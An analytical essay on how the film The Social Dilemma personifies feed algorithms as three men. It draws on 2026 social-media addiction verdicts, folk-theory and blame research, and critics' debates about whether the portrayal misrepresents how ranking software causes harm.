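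Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning* goes further and names Mark Zuckerberg. It is a companion to *The Social Network*, the 2010 film Sorkin wrote about Facebook's origins. Rotten Tomatoes lists its cinema release date as October 9, 2026. Mikey Madison plays Haugen, and Jeremy Allen White plays Jeff Horwitz, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter she gave Facebook's internal documents to. According to the radio station 105.7 KOKZ, someone in the trailer accuses Zuckerberg, played by Jeremy Strong, of turning a "fire hose of bad information" on society, and he answers that he is not the one who's lying.

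The synopsis on the official site for *The Social Reckoning* calls this "a true David and Goliath story" about a young engineer. Haugen was a product manager, and as much an insider as anyone in *The Social Dilemma*. Unlike most of them, she left with thousands of pages of documents, so the case against the company doesn't depend on her memory or remorse. The credits also list Roger McNamee as an executive producer. He is presumably the early Facebook investor who appears in *The Social Dilemma*, which would mean that one of Farrell's prodigals is involved in this film too.

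Putting Zuckerberg on screen addresses Pankova's complaint, and his voting control makes it fairer to blame him than most chief executives. But as with Eggers's Tom Stenton, audiences may conclude that the company would have been harmless under a more honest man.

### What the jury had to decide

In 2026 American courts began to put these questions to juries. Kaley, a 20-year-old woman whom court papers call K.G.M., sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial in Los Angeles.

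Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for what other people post. To get around it, Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so the user never reaches the end. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the companies objected repeatedly during the trial that the questioning had moved from design to content.

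The jurors answered seven questions about each company. The first two on the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) were whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and whether its negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." The law treats fault and cause separately, so the jury could have found Meta negligent but answered no to the second question.

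The other five questions concerned warnings. The jurors had to decide whether Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous for minors and that users would not realise it. They then decided whether Meta had failed to give an adequate warning, whether a reasonable company would have given one, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. They answered yes to all seven questions, and the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) records the same answers.

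On March 25 the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owed 70% and Google, which owns YouTube, 30%. It also found that the companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, divided the same way, bringing Meta's total to $4.2 million and Google's to $1.8 million. The Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design* reported that the jurors split 10–2 on negligence and harm. A civil verdict in California needs nine of the twelve jurors.

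The jury came closest to a moral judgement when it found malice. In California, a company acts with malice if it intends to hurt someone, or if its conduct is despicable and it knowingly disregards other people's safety. Under that definition, the defence in *The Social Dilemma* that nobody intended the harm could fail even if it is true.

Neither verdict form mentions a recommender system or ranking. The jurors decided that something about the design or operation of each product harmed Kaley, but they did not have to say which feature. Their verdict is therefore poor evidence that the choice of posts in a feed harmed her, as it harms Ben in *The Social Dilemma*.

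Meta responded that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." But the jury was considering whether Instagram was a substantial cause of Kaley's problems, and the law allows a harm to have several causes. Meta's response would be a good answer to the claim that Instagram was the only one. The verdict also doesn't contradict the experiments that found no lasting effect of ranking on adults' wellbeing. An average effect close to zero is compatible with serious harm to a few people, and Kaley was a child when she started using the apps. Likewise, a finding about her is little evidence of how many others the apps have harmed.

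The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube did the same later that month, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The Section 230 question could affect thousands of other lawsuits that rely on the same distinction between a platform's design and its content.

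A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its apps were for young people. The company faced a $375 million penalty, which it said it would appeal. A judge later ordered it to pay another $567 million into a state fund for teenagers' mental health. In August, Meta reached settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The settlements came days into a California trial, one day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified.

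Settlements have since prevented a second Los Angeles verdict. Two teenagers' claims were due to be heard together in November. TikTok and YouTube settled with both teenagers some weeks beforehand, Meta finished settling on October 30, and Snap followed on November 2, two days before opening statements. Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been expected to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Sources close to Meta told the AFP news agency that the company had settled for business reasons. Sarah Gardner, a child-safety campaigner interviewed in Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026), believes that Snap was afraid of what its internal documents would reveal.

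The settlement terms are confidential. The plaintiffs get money sooner and without the risk of losing, but the public won't hear the testimony or a jury's answers to the seven questions. Snap and TikTok have now settled before trial in each of these Los Angeles cases, so no jury there has decided whether either company was negligent.

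## What a human face does to understanding and blame

The jurors in Los Angeles could learn how Instagram and YouTube work from witnesses and documents, but most people have only what appears on their phones. A folk theory is an ordinary user's explanation of how an algorithm works. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) links these theories to the secrecy of the platforms, which leaves users to guess and adds to their hostility towards complex algorithms. A film that gives the software a face could change both a viewer's folk theory and whom the viewer blames. Researchers have studied both, though seldom with films.

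### Blaming a friend for the feed

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, for an early study of Facebook's feed. They asked each user to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story all her friends could see, and to say whether it would appear in the user's own feed. Twenty-five didn't know that Facebook filtered anything and assumed the story would appear. If they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or hadn't logged in often enough.

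The researchers then showed participants their Facebook feeds alongside everything their friends had posted. Many were surprised and angry, especially when the missing posts came from family or close friends. Some had noticed a friend's absence before and concluded that the friend was leaving them out, which gave the paper its title.

These users had mistakenly attributed a ranking decision to the wishes of a friend or relative. Three men at a control panel are a poor likeness of a ranking model, but a user who pictured them would at least not think that her cousin had dropped her.

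The anger mostly passed, and by the end of the session participants were largely satisfied with their feeds. When the researchers wrote to them two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as before. They also used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it. Learning about the filter without being given a villain to blame didn't turn them against the company, though the study had only 40 participants and no comparison group.

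Awareness seems to have been higher by the time *The Social Dilemma* reached Netflix. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020), which appeared a month earlier, found that 16 of 18 participants knew about the recommendations. They could say what influenced the recommendations but not how, and the paper suggests that news coverage may have made people aware of algorithms without helping them understand how they work. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* similarly describes users' understanding across the wider research as uneven and dependent on context. If the same was true of the film's audience, many viewers already knew that software chose their posts, and the control room could give them an idea of how it did so.

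### Spotify as a buddy

The closest study of users who personify a recommender comes from Costa Rica. In *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*, Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues (2020) interviewed 30 people and held four focus groups with another 22. They asked the focus groups to draw how the service worked. Most participants were educated and used Spotify heavily. Two folk theories stood out, and some people held both.

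| | Spotify as a buddy | Spotify as a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Typical drawing | A figure with eyes, limbs or a smile | Boxes, circles or the company's logo |
| How it chooses music | It watches you and works out what people like you tend to enjoy | It calculates from your own feedback and becomes more precise |
| How users deal with it | They accept being watched, but complain when it is pushy | They "train" it by accepting some songs and deleting others |

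People who pictured the software as a buddy understood it about as well as those who pictured a machine. They knew that recommendations depend on similar people, but they thought this meant people of the same age and background rather than people who behave alike. Those who pictured a machine were right that the system learns from their reactions, but they tended to think its calculations involved only them.

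Technical training didn't determine which theory a person held. Pablo, an electrical engineer, drew Spotify as a smiling stick figure and called it "the little dummy", while some artists saw a system. A separate study, *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories*, sorted Spotify users' ideas into seven theories, so the two from Costa Rica are unlikely to cover everyone.

One participant, Maria, said that Spotify wanted to be her friend because it was making money, and that "he is not feeling anything behind that smile". Imagining the service as a person led her to a fair description of the company's interest in its users. For other participants, the friendly figure made surveillance easier to accept, because they saw it as a buddy who watched them to find them better songs. The men who watch Ben are meant to have the opposite effect. In his later book *Living with Algorithms*,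 Siles extended the work to Netflix and TikTok and found a more balanced relationship between users and algorithms than the idea of total control suggests.

People can also describe an algorithm as a person without believing it is one. In a British focus group about food videos, an 18-year-old woman said that a "little spy" in her TikTok put videos on her page. When another member told her it was the algorithm, she repeated that it was a spy, then agreed that "algorithm" was the proper name. According to *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, some British participants mocked the algorithm in this way while still following its suggestions. Jamaican participants were less cynical and treated it as something they had to work with. Counting every "spy" or "buddy" as a false belief would therefore overstate how confused users are.

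### What happens to blame

Researchers need an experiment to test whether describing an algorithm differently changes whom people blame, because interviews can show only how people describe it. Most such experiments use short written scenarios called vignettes. Participants all read about the same harm, but the researchers randomly vary one detail.

Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), ran eight studies with more than 3,900 people in the United States, Canada and Norway. Participants read about hiring decisions that were unfair to women. When an algorithm had made the decisions instead of a person, they were less outraged and less likely to consider the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers attributed the difference to motive, because people didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced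 in the way a manager can. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

This result gives film-makers a reason to use a villain. If people are less outraged by a harm because they see no bad motive behind it, showing three men gloating over a teenager could bring the outrage back. That is an inference, though, because the main comparison was between software and people, and an actor playing software doesn't fit either category.

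Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) examines mind perception, the degree to which people think that something can plan, feel or know what it is doing. In the first of three studies, participants considered AI systems in scenarios based on real cases, such as software that attached a racist label to a photograph. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more. Because this was only a correlation, Joo then varied how the AI was described. Readers who learned that an AI had a name, an age, a height and a hobby blamed it more than readers who got a plain description.

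Whether the humanlike AI reduced the company's blame depended on how Joo asked about it. When participants had to divide the blame among everyone involved, those who had read about the humanlike AI gave the company less. When they rated each party separately, they blamed the company just as much. Both can be true because the company's share of the blame falls if its own rating stays the same while another party's rises.

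| Description | Blame for the AI | Blame for the company | Company's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| With a name and hobby | 6 | 8 | 57% |

Readers in the second row are just as critical of the company as those in the first, but they also blame someone else, so the company's share of the total blame is smaller.

To support a law on feeds, someone needs only to think that the companies have behaved badly enough, so separate ratings of blame are relevant to that decision. Shares of blame matter when people have to divide something limited, such as damages or a regulator's time. The Los Angeles jurors had to divide Kaley's award between Meta and Google, and couldn't have assigned any of it to the algorithms, because software can't be a defendant.

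Giving AI a human face can also shift responsibility from one person to another. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500, and press coverage often described the AI as the artist. Ziv Epstein and colleagues used the sale as the basis for *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). They found that people who saw the AI as more humanlike gave it more responsibility. In an experiment, some participants read about AI as a tool that an artist used, and others as an agent that created the work. Those who read the agent version gave less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had developed the system.

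If the same thing happened with feeds, giving the algorithm a face wouldn't necessarily protect the people who built it from blame. But the result concerned credit for a painting, and it may not apply to blame for a teenager's misery. The scenario also gave readers a technologist to consider, whereas the control room has no engineer.

An agreeable character can reduce blame. Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator for *The Mind in the Machine* (2014). Some had a car that drove itself, and others had the same car with a name, Iris, and a woman's voice. The simulation included a crash that was another driver's fault. People with Iris trusted the car more and blamed it less for the crash than those with the unnamed self-driving car. Because Iris had done nothing wrong, seeming to have a mind probably made her look competent, whereas it made the wrongdoing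 of Joo's AI look more deliberate.

Humanlike language does not always have an effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in humanlike terms. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the products described that way. This result concerns trust, not blame, but it gives reason to doubt that a few human words reliably change how people judge a machine.

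All these experiments present readers with a particular machine or company, but a film's audience may start by blaming somebody else. In 2025 the Norman Lear Center at the University of Southern California analysed 76 television episodes and films that dealt with the harms of social media. According to USC Annenberg's *The harms of social media are largely blamed on individuals*, most treated the problem as one of personal weakness or parenting. Only six blamed technology companies, and only four proposed a systemic solution. Luminate, which funded the study, campaigns on the subject, and the study did not test how the stories affect viewers. Still, a viewer used to such stories might come to *The Social Dilemma* ready to blame Ben or his mother. For that viewer, the three men could reduce the blame placed on the family, whatever their effect on the blame placed on Facebook.

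### People who watched the film

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to watch *The Social Dilemma* and compared them with people who didn't, and no one appears to have tested the control-room scenes separately from the interviews. Claims that the film taught its audience something, or misled it, rest on weaker evidence.

Putri and Hersinta (2024), in *Understanding Digital Literacy Using Film*, held three online focus groups with ten students in Indonesia, aged 18 to 25, who had all seen the film. Most said it had given them a new perspective. One had stopped using Instagram for a few days, and another had begun to limit their time on social media and take more care with personal data. Undergraduates worried mainly about self-control, and postgraduates about tracking and privacy.

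Putri and Hersinta conclude that the film "proves that digital literacy can be taught" by showing it. Their evidence can't support that, because they didn't test the students before the film or compare them with anyone who hadn't seen it. A student who calls a documentary eye-opening may not be able to explain what was in it. One student said they could now "see how the algorithm works", and then talked about stolen data. Feeds do depend on user data, but the platforms mostly record it under terms that users have accepted, and theft is a poor description of how software ranks posts.

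None of the students mentions the three men in the first impressions that Putri and Hersinta quote. They talk about data, tracking, time and control, which also come up in the interviews. Raicu doubted that viewers understand the men are software. It would be easy to ask viewers about this, but these focus groups were about digital literacy.

A study of a different film offers some support for drama as a teaching method. Golbeck and Mauriello compared how well a written document, an interactive app and a horror-style film helped Facebook users understand what happened to their data. According to the summary in *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025), the film taught people most and the document least. This suggests that a frightening presentation can still teach facts. But it is easier to explain what data a company collects than how a ranking score works, and the comparison can't separate the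 effect of fear from the advantages of film over text.

What viewers say straight after a film is also a poor guide to what they will do. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* reports randomised experiments with a film about eating fewer animal products. In one, the film substantially raised people's intention to cut down. In another, with very similar participants, it had little or no effect on what they reported eating 12 days later. Either the intentions faded, or people had given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The same explanations could apply to the Indonesian student's few days without Instagram.

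People's first reactions can also understate how much their behaviour will change. For *Impressively Scary* (2025), researchers showed people the machine-learning models inside social media apps and interviewed them. Six participants reported changing their behaviour in the short term, and eight reported a change later. Four of those eight had at first felt that the models didn't apply to them. One participant used Instagram less but Reddit more. These are self-reports from a small group, but they followed a demonstration of real software with no characters.

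### From a paragraph to 94 minutes

The vignette studies show that the way a machine is described can change how much people blame it, and sometimes how they divide blame among the people around it. We can't infer from them the size or even the direction of the effect for *The Social Dilemma*. A name and a hobby take a few seconds to read, while Kartheiser's characters recur over 94 minutes, with jokes and an ending. That could make the effect much stronger, but it could also be weaker because viewers know they are watching an actor, whereas readers of a vignette may take the AI's description at face value.

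Between the control-room scenes, the film also includes interviews with people such as Justin Rosenstein, who describe the software without personifying it. Viewers might remember these corrections or only the men in the control room, and no vignette includes experts who contradict the story halfway through. People who choose such a film on Netflix may also be worried about their phones already, so surveys of its audience would find worried people even if the film had changed nobody's mind.

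The harms differ too. In a vignette about hiring, an identifiable company rejects identifiable women, whereas a harm caused by diffuse optimization would give readers no single decision to judge. Bigman's finding that people look for a motive suggests they would be even calmer about such a harm, but he and his colleagues studied discrimination, not harms of this kind.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the face by making a second version of the film. A narrator would replace the control room, giving the same information over pictures of servers in scenes of the same length. Cutting the control room without replacing it would also remove information, such as the software's comparison of Ben with similar users. Researchers would assign people to one version at random, test what they understood, and ask about blame both ways, as Joo did. They would ask again some months later and, with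 permission, check phone records instead of relying on memory.

The number of viewers they would need depends on the size of the difference they hoped to find. For an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the formula is approximately:

viewers per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.5 would require about 63 people per version, and detecting a difference of 0.2 would require 392. A difference of 0.1, which is larger than many of the effects in the feed experiments, would require 1,568 per version. More than 3,100 people would then have to watch for 94 minutes each, a total of about 4,900 hours. That is probably part of the reason psychologists use written paragraphs instead of films.

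## The argument that personification misrepresents the harm

Nobody has measured what the control room in *The Social Dilemma* does to viewers, but several critics were sure that it gives them a false idea of how feeds do harm. Their reviews contain the reasoning in fragments. Assembled, it has three premises:

1. Viewers treat the three men as a model of the software behind a feed.
2. The men have features that the software lacks.
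3. Viewers who attribute those features to the software will misjudge what causes the harm and what would reduce it.

The control room misleads its audience if the men have features that the software lacks, viewers attribute those features to the software, and doing so changes what they think anyone should do about it. The men wear cardigans and software doesn't, for example, but that difference won't affect what viewers think anyone should do.

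### Do viewers take the men as a model?

A character can stand for something without misleading the audience. Few children probably left *Inside Out* believing that characters operate a console in their heads. *The Social Dilemma* also helps its viewers, because Justin Rosenstein tells them partway through that an AI is a metaphor. The Spinoff's review, *The problem with The Social Dilemma*, clearly treats the men as symbols, calling them "anthropomorphised pillars of evil" and matching them to engagement, growth and monetisation.

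Reviewers watch more attentively than most people, though. Raicu doubted that every viewer would realise the men are software, and pointed out that many keen users of social media don't know that algorithms select the posts they see. Those users have no better understanding with which to correct the portrayal. The media scholar Wendy Chun worried about a different mistake. In comments to the Canadian broadcaster CBC that Techdirt reproduces, she noted that people become afraid when they think real humans have access to all their information, when in fact algorithms are predicting their behaviour. A viewer could know that the men are software and still feel that a person is watching.

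It is hard to defend the film by saying the men weren't intended as a model, because its website explains what the avatar of Ben represents. In *'Social Dilemma' Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film*, an interview with Kantrowitz, Harris also called the growth man's work a "pretty accurate representation" of what companies do.

However, people don't assume that a model shares every feature with the thing it represents. Passengers use a metro map without believing that the tunnels run in straight lines. Most viewers probably learn something about feeds from the three men, which is enough to support the first premise, but whether they learn something false depends on which of the men's features they attribute to feeds.

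### Where the men differ from a feed

Parts of the control room are accurate. The men choose between options by comparing predicted probabilities, and they base the predictions on people who behave like Ben. Vickie Curtis, one of the film's writers, explained the second point at Connecticut College with a hypothetical company that found 29 people just like her interviewer in his neighbourhood and showed him whatever they were responding to.

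Harris defended the growth man with an example from Facebook. An early insider had told him that users who added friends on their own ended up with about 150. The growth team wanted more, so it built a feature called People You May Know. According to Harris, such systems favour the connections most likely to keep a user coming back. The growth man does something similar when he looks for a way to bring Ben back to his phone. But in Harris's example, the people on the growth team decided that 150 friends were not enough, and the control room has no such people.

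The men are less accurate in other respects.

| Feature | The three men | A real feed |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | They want Ben back and enjoy getting him | The software raises a score that people at the company defined |
| Attention to one user | They watch Ben all day | The software runs the same kind of calculation for every user |
| Deliberation | They discuss options and plan several steps ahead | The software estimates probabilities, weights them, adds them up and sorts |
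| Unity | They work as a team and finally merge into one | Separate teams build many programs, and staff add rules by hand |
| Knowledge of the user | They understand who Ana is and why she matters to Ben | The company has a record of behaviour to compare with other people's |
| Capacity for doubt | They ask whether the feed is good for Ben and dismiss the question | Only staff can ask it |

The men's intentions are partly based on fact. In TheWrap's *Facebook Criticizes Netflix Doc 'The Social Dilemma' for 'Distorted View'*, the film's director, Jeff Orlowski, said of the apps that "they were designed to get us to come back". In the control room scenes, the film transfers that aim from the designers to the software and adds aims that nobody at a company need have had, such as getting Ben to a rally.

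The idea of three men watching a single user is much further from reality. Harris puts the number of people on these services at three billion, so giving each of them three watchers would take nine billion men, more than the population of the world. Software can serve that many people because it applies a shared formula to all of them. This affects the choice of remedy, because a change to the formula reaches every user at once, while a boy who escapes his watchers helps only himself.

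The men also plan ahead, winning Ben back with a notification, showing him videos, and then selling his attention. A ranking model mostly scores the posts available at one moment, although some companies narrow this difference by training models to predict longer-term results, such as whether a user will return next week. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harris for *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020), attributes a stronger claim to the film, that the algorithms try to change what people believe and enjoy to make them easier to predict. Recommendations could narrow a person's habits without any such strategy, as when Ben stops engaging with sports after weeks of political videos. Showing that there was a strategy would require evidence that a company had trained its software to make people more predictable, not just to predict them.

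In The Yale Review, Anna Shechtman writes that there is no such thing as "The Algorithm", or even "the Facebook algorithm". She compares using the phrase to calling your car "my wheels" and then insisting that the wheels are reinventing everything. In her view, talking about what technology makes people do attributes more agency to hardware and software than to the people who develop and use them. For most of the film, the control room avoids the idea of a single agent better than ordinary speech does, because it has three men with different goals, but this advantage ends when they merge.

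Chun and Curtis seem to disagree about how well companies know their users. Chun said that the information behind personalised advertisements doesn't reflect a deep knowledge of anyone, although much of it is accurate. Curtis told her audience that companies record things people don't know about themselves, such as how fast they scroll, and agreed that a company could know more about a person than he does. Both can be right, because a company can record facts that a person doesn't know about himself without understanding him. A platform can detect that Ben stopped liking Ana's posts without knowing what a break-up is.

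The last row of the table separates doubt from uncertainty. Software handles uncertainty well, for example by expressing it as a 62.3% chance. The growth man doubts whether the work is worth doing. A viewer who thinks the software can have such doubts may conclude that it needs a better conscience.

### Goals without a personality

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave defenders of personification their best reply with the intentional stance, his term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. One of his examples was a chess computer. In principle someone could predict its next move from the physics of its chips or from its program, but an opponent does much better by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, and so will protect its queen. The assumption is justified if the predictions are good, and an opponent can make it without believing that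 the computer would enjoy winning.

The same approach works for a feed, up to a point. Someone who assumes that the feed "wants" Ben to keep scrolling and "knows" what similar people watched will correctly predict that finishing a clip will bring him more like it, even if she has never heard of a ranking score. The three men encourage this way of thinking.

The predictions go wrong when somebody interferes. Suppose a company cut the weight on comments to zero. The three men would notice Ben slipping away and look for another way to hold him. A ranking model would sort posts by the new weighted sum and do nothing to restore the old one. Any resistance would come from people, such as managers with a revenue target or posters who had made a living from arguments and now needed another way to get attention. A viewer who expects the software to fight back will overestimate how hard the software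 is to control and may overlook the people who would object.

So the intentional stance supports giving the software a goal, but not the rest of the men's personalities. Curtis mostly kept to this limit when she spoke at Connecticut College. She said that no person makes the decisions and called the algorithm "radically indifferent", because it doesn't know that it is interacting with people or that they have lives away from the screen. She also said that it doesn't want anything bad for humans and is "just trying to put out what you are most likely to stare at", which attributes only a goal to it.

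Curtis's account of indifference describes a feed better than the characters she helped to write. The three men know that Ben is a person, and they follow his life away from the screen closely enough to use his ex-girlfriend against him. They are callous, not indifferent in her sense. Curtis wasn't always consistent, and also spoke of "monsters" and of not wanting to feed "that creature". She also went too far when she said that the people running a company don't know what its algorithm is doing. They can't explain every choice it makes, but Facebook's staff knew a good deal about which posts their formula favoured.

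Two technology reporters linked the film to conspiracy theories, a more serious charge than using a misleading metaphor. Casey Newton, in The Verge's *What 'The Social Dilemma' misunderstands about social networks*, described the men as "a fictional trio of sociopaths" and thought the film's "cartoon super villain view" mirrored right-wing conspiracy theories about a secret elite. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* could imagine a believer in QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a hidden cabal, concluding from the film that the cabal was in California.

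When Kantrowitz read these remarks to him, Harris denied that the film suggests any such group. He said it shows platforms that have "a mind of their own" and that nobody understands. He thus answered the charge about a cabal by replacing human plotters with a plotting machine, the mistake Raicu had complained about.

Harris gave a better answer when Kantrowitz pressed him on the "three guys", calling the objection "a fair critique". He said he understood the men in the script as "amoral algorithms", each maximising its own goal, and that he might have missed some moustache-twirling in how they came across. But the problem is in the script as well as the acting, because the men discuss whether the feed is good for Ben, which an amoral algorithm would not consider.

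### Criticism that flatters the product

If portraying feeds as men makes them look more powerful than they are, the companies that run them might have reason to be pleased. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and repeats inflated claims about a technology's power. VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* traces the idea to his essay *You're Doing It Wrong* and applies it to warnings about social media and artificial intelligence from people with something to sell.

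The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow has applied the term to Facebook several times. In *Facebook thrives on criticism of "disinformation"*, Doctorow (2021) points out that the company tells advertisers its data and machine learning can get past people's critical faculties and sell them things, while its critics say the same tools get past those faculties and fill people with lies. He finds it odd that critics who say, correctly in his view, that Facebook lies constantly still believe its sales pitch. In EFF (2020) he called the belief in such powers "a kind of backhanded compliment", because calling someone an evil genius still credits them with genius.

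The control room fits this description in places. A salesman could show advertisers the scene in which the men's notification brings Ben back to his phone. Mike Masnick of Techdirt accused the film of claiming that social media has "godlike control", and said of the three men's methods that this is "not how any of this works". He overstates the case a little when he complains that the men magically force a girl to interact with Ben. They only show him her posts and the dots that mean she is typing. Their control also has limits, since they lose Ben for a while and have to work with probabilities, but none of their setbacks lasts.

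A dispute over Shoshana Zuboff, one of the academics in the film, concerns the difference between what a company promises and what it delivers. Masnick quoted a former Facebook employee, Antonio García Martínez, who mocked her for describing "a world of certainty" and asked why, in that case, he spent his days building probabilistic models. Pixel Envy's *'The Social Dilemma' Dilemma* replied that Zuboff had said the companies "sell certainty", which is a claim about their marketing that a critic can make without believing the marketing. It cited a study that found behavioural targeting had barely increased publishers' advertising revenue. The control room blurs the distinction between promise and delivery because the audience sees the promises come true.

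Doctorow's evidence that the real powers are weak includes an experiment, discussed in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, in which Facebook tried to get 61 million American users to vote. About 280,000 people voted who otherwise would not have. He puts the effect at 0.39%, or roughly four extra voters in an average precinct of 1,100, but dividing 280,000 by 61 million gives 0.46%, or five voters, which is still small.

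Some American elections are decided by margins like these, though Doctorow says they aren't. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 0.2% of the vote. A general appeal to vote would change such a result only if the extra voters leaned heavily towards one candidate, but a company could choose whom to remind. The experiment therefore supports Doctorow's view that Facebook had little power over any one person, but it doesn't show that the total effect was harmless. It also tested only a single message about voting, so it is weak evidence of what years of ranked posts might do. The ranked feed on X did shift some opinions within weeks, though users changed much less than Ben does.

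Doctorow doesn't think the platforms are harmless either. In *Zuck's Empire of Oily Rags* (2018), he argues that critics confuse automated persuasion with automated targeting. In his account, advertising systems made it easy to find people who were already fearful or racist, but did not convert sensible people. Ben's story contains both targeting, when the men find him among thousands of similar users, and persuasion, when he moves from soccer practice to a political rally. The control room scenes present the persuasion as the natural result of good targeting. A viewer could accept that the targeting works and still ask for evidence of the persuasion.

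### Facebook's rebuttal

Facebook's *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020) objects to the film in seven points. The company accused the film-makers of giving a distorted account of social media "to create a convenient scapegoat" for difficult social problems, and of leaving out current employees and experts who disagreed. Facebook had an obvious interest in the matter, since the film called for laws that would restrict the company.

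Facebook said of the control room that portraying algorithms as "mad" might suit a conspiracy documentary but that the reality was "a lot less entertaining". The three men are calculating, not mad, so the word may be a joke about *Mad Men*, the television series in which Kartheiser made his name. Facebook also compared its algorithms to those of Amazon, Uber, dating apps and Netflix. The comparison is fair as a description of the technique, but it doesn't settle whether Facebook's version does harm, because the results depend on what a company sets its software to increase.

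The rebuttal's main evidence was the 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions". Facebook said the change had cut the time people spent on the service by 50 million hours a day. That is roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion or so daily users. The cut is evidence against the idea that Facebook always chose whatever kept people scrolling longest. But the new formula still rewarded engagement, and the rebuttal omits Facebook's own finding that the formula favoured divisive articles.

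Facebook also wrote that polarizing news sources make up a tiny percentage of what most people see, but admitted that some of their posts "get a lot of interactions, likes or comments", which were the actions its formula counted. The company was probably right that most of a feed is posts from friends and family, and right that polarization is older than Facebook. It could have answered the film much more convincingly by publishing the formula's weights, which the public learned only after Frances Haugen's leak a year later.

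Facebook's objection to the scapegoat is also awkward for Facebook. If the algorithm isn't a character with a will, then the people who chose its metric are responsible for what it favours, and they worked for Facebook.

### Replacing the men or changing the metric

Two hypothetical viewers, Ruth and Owen, are equally angry about what happens to Ben. Ruth wants the three men replaced. Since they don't exist, she decides they stand for the staff who run the feed, and wants the company to hire kinder people. Owen wants the company to change what the feed is designed to increase.

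In the earlier invented example, an angry post about parking ranked above a cousin's holiday photo when a reshare had a weight of 30. The parking post would still come first if Ruth got her kinder staff and they left the formula alone. Cutting the weight to 1.5, as Owen wants, would put the photo first even if the old staff stayed.

This supports Owen's view, but Ruth's demand has some use, because managers who care about users are more likely to change the formulas. Owen still has to know which change would help, and he can't judge that from a formula's aims alone, since he would have approved of the aims of Facebook's 2018 formula.

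It also isn't clear that the control room produces many viewers like Ruth. Each man stands for one of the company's goals, so a viewer who wants to get rid of the engagement man is already close to wanting a feed that doesn't maximise engagement. She is mistaken if she thinks the problem is his character, because a kinder man with the same job would still look for whatever keeps Ben scrolling. The film-makers encourage this mistake by having the men consider Ben's welfare and dismiss it.

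The third premise is false if it is about all viewers. A writer for Scary Mommy, a website for parents, saw the same three men as everyone else, yet concluded that the most important step was to press elected officials to regulate the industry. She thought that people who took the message to be "delete your accounts" had missed the point. Her article doesn't show how common her reaction was.

The premise is more plausible for viewers who get little other guidance. *Netflix's The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media* (Barnet and Bossio, 2020) describes the film as fairly accurate about how platforms harvest personal data but finds no tangible solution in it. Viewers who have to work out a remedy alone will probably start from whatever the film presented as the cause.

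Harris was more specific in his interview with Wiblin, where he suggested that Congress might require large platforms to replace targeted advertising with subscriptions, and that job candidates should ask Facebook's interviewers what the company was doing to fix its business model. Both ideas are about incentives, and neither depends on the men. But Harris also asked whether anyone would trust "a single human being" with knowledge of three billion people's psychological weaknesses. That is a sensible question about a chief executive with Mark Zuckerberg's voting power, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much a comment should count.

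Exaggerating the software's power can distort the choice of remedy more than giving it a bad character does. In a summary of his book *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, published by Boing Boing (2020), Doctorow says that Zuboff's theory leads her to doubt traditional remedies such as breaking up companies. If machine learning can control minds, customers can no longer punish a bad firm by leaving, and competition won't help. Doctorow thinks the companies' influence comes mainly from monopoly. People believe a dominant search engine's wrong answers because they use no other, and a regulator can do something about that. His remedy is incomplete, since several smaller social networks competing for advertising could all rank posts by engagement. Still, someone who takes the three men's success rate literally might reject antitrust law because they overestimate the software's power.

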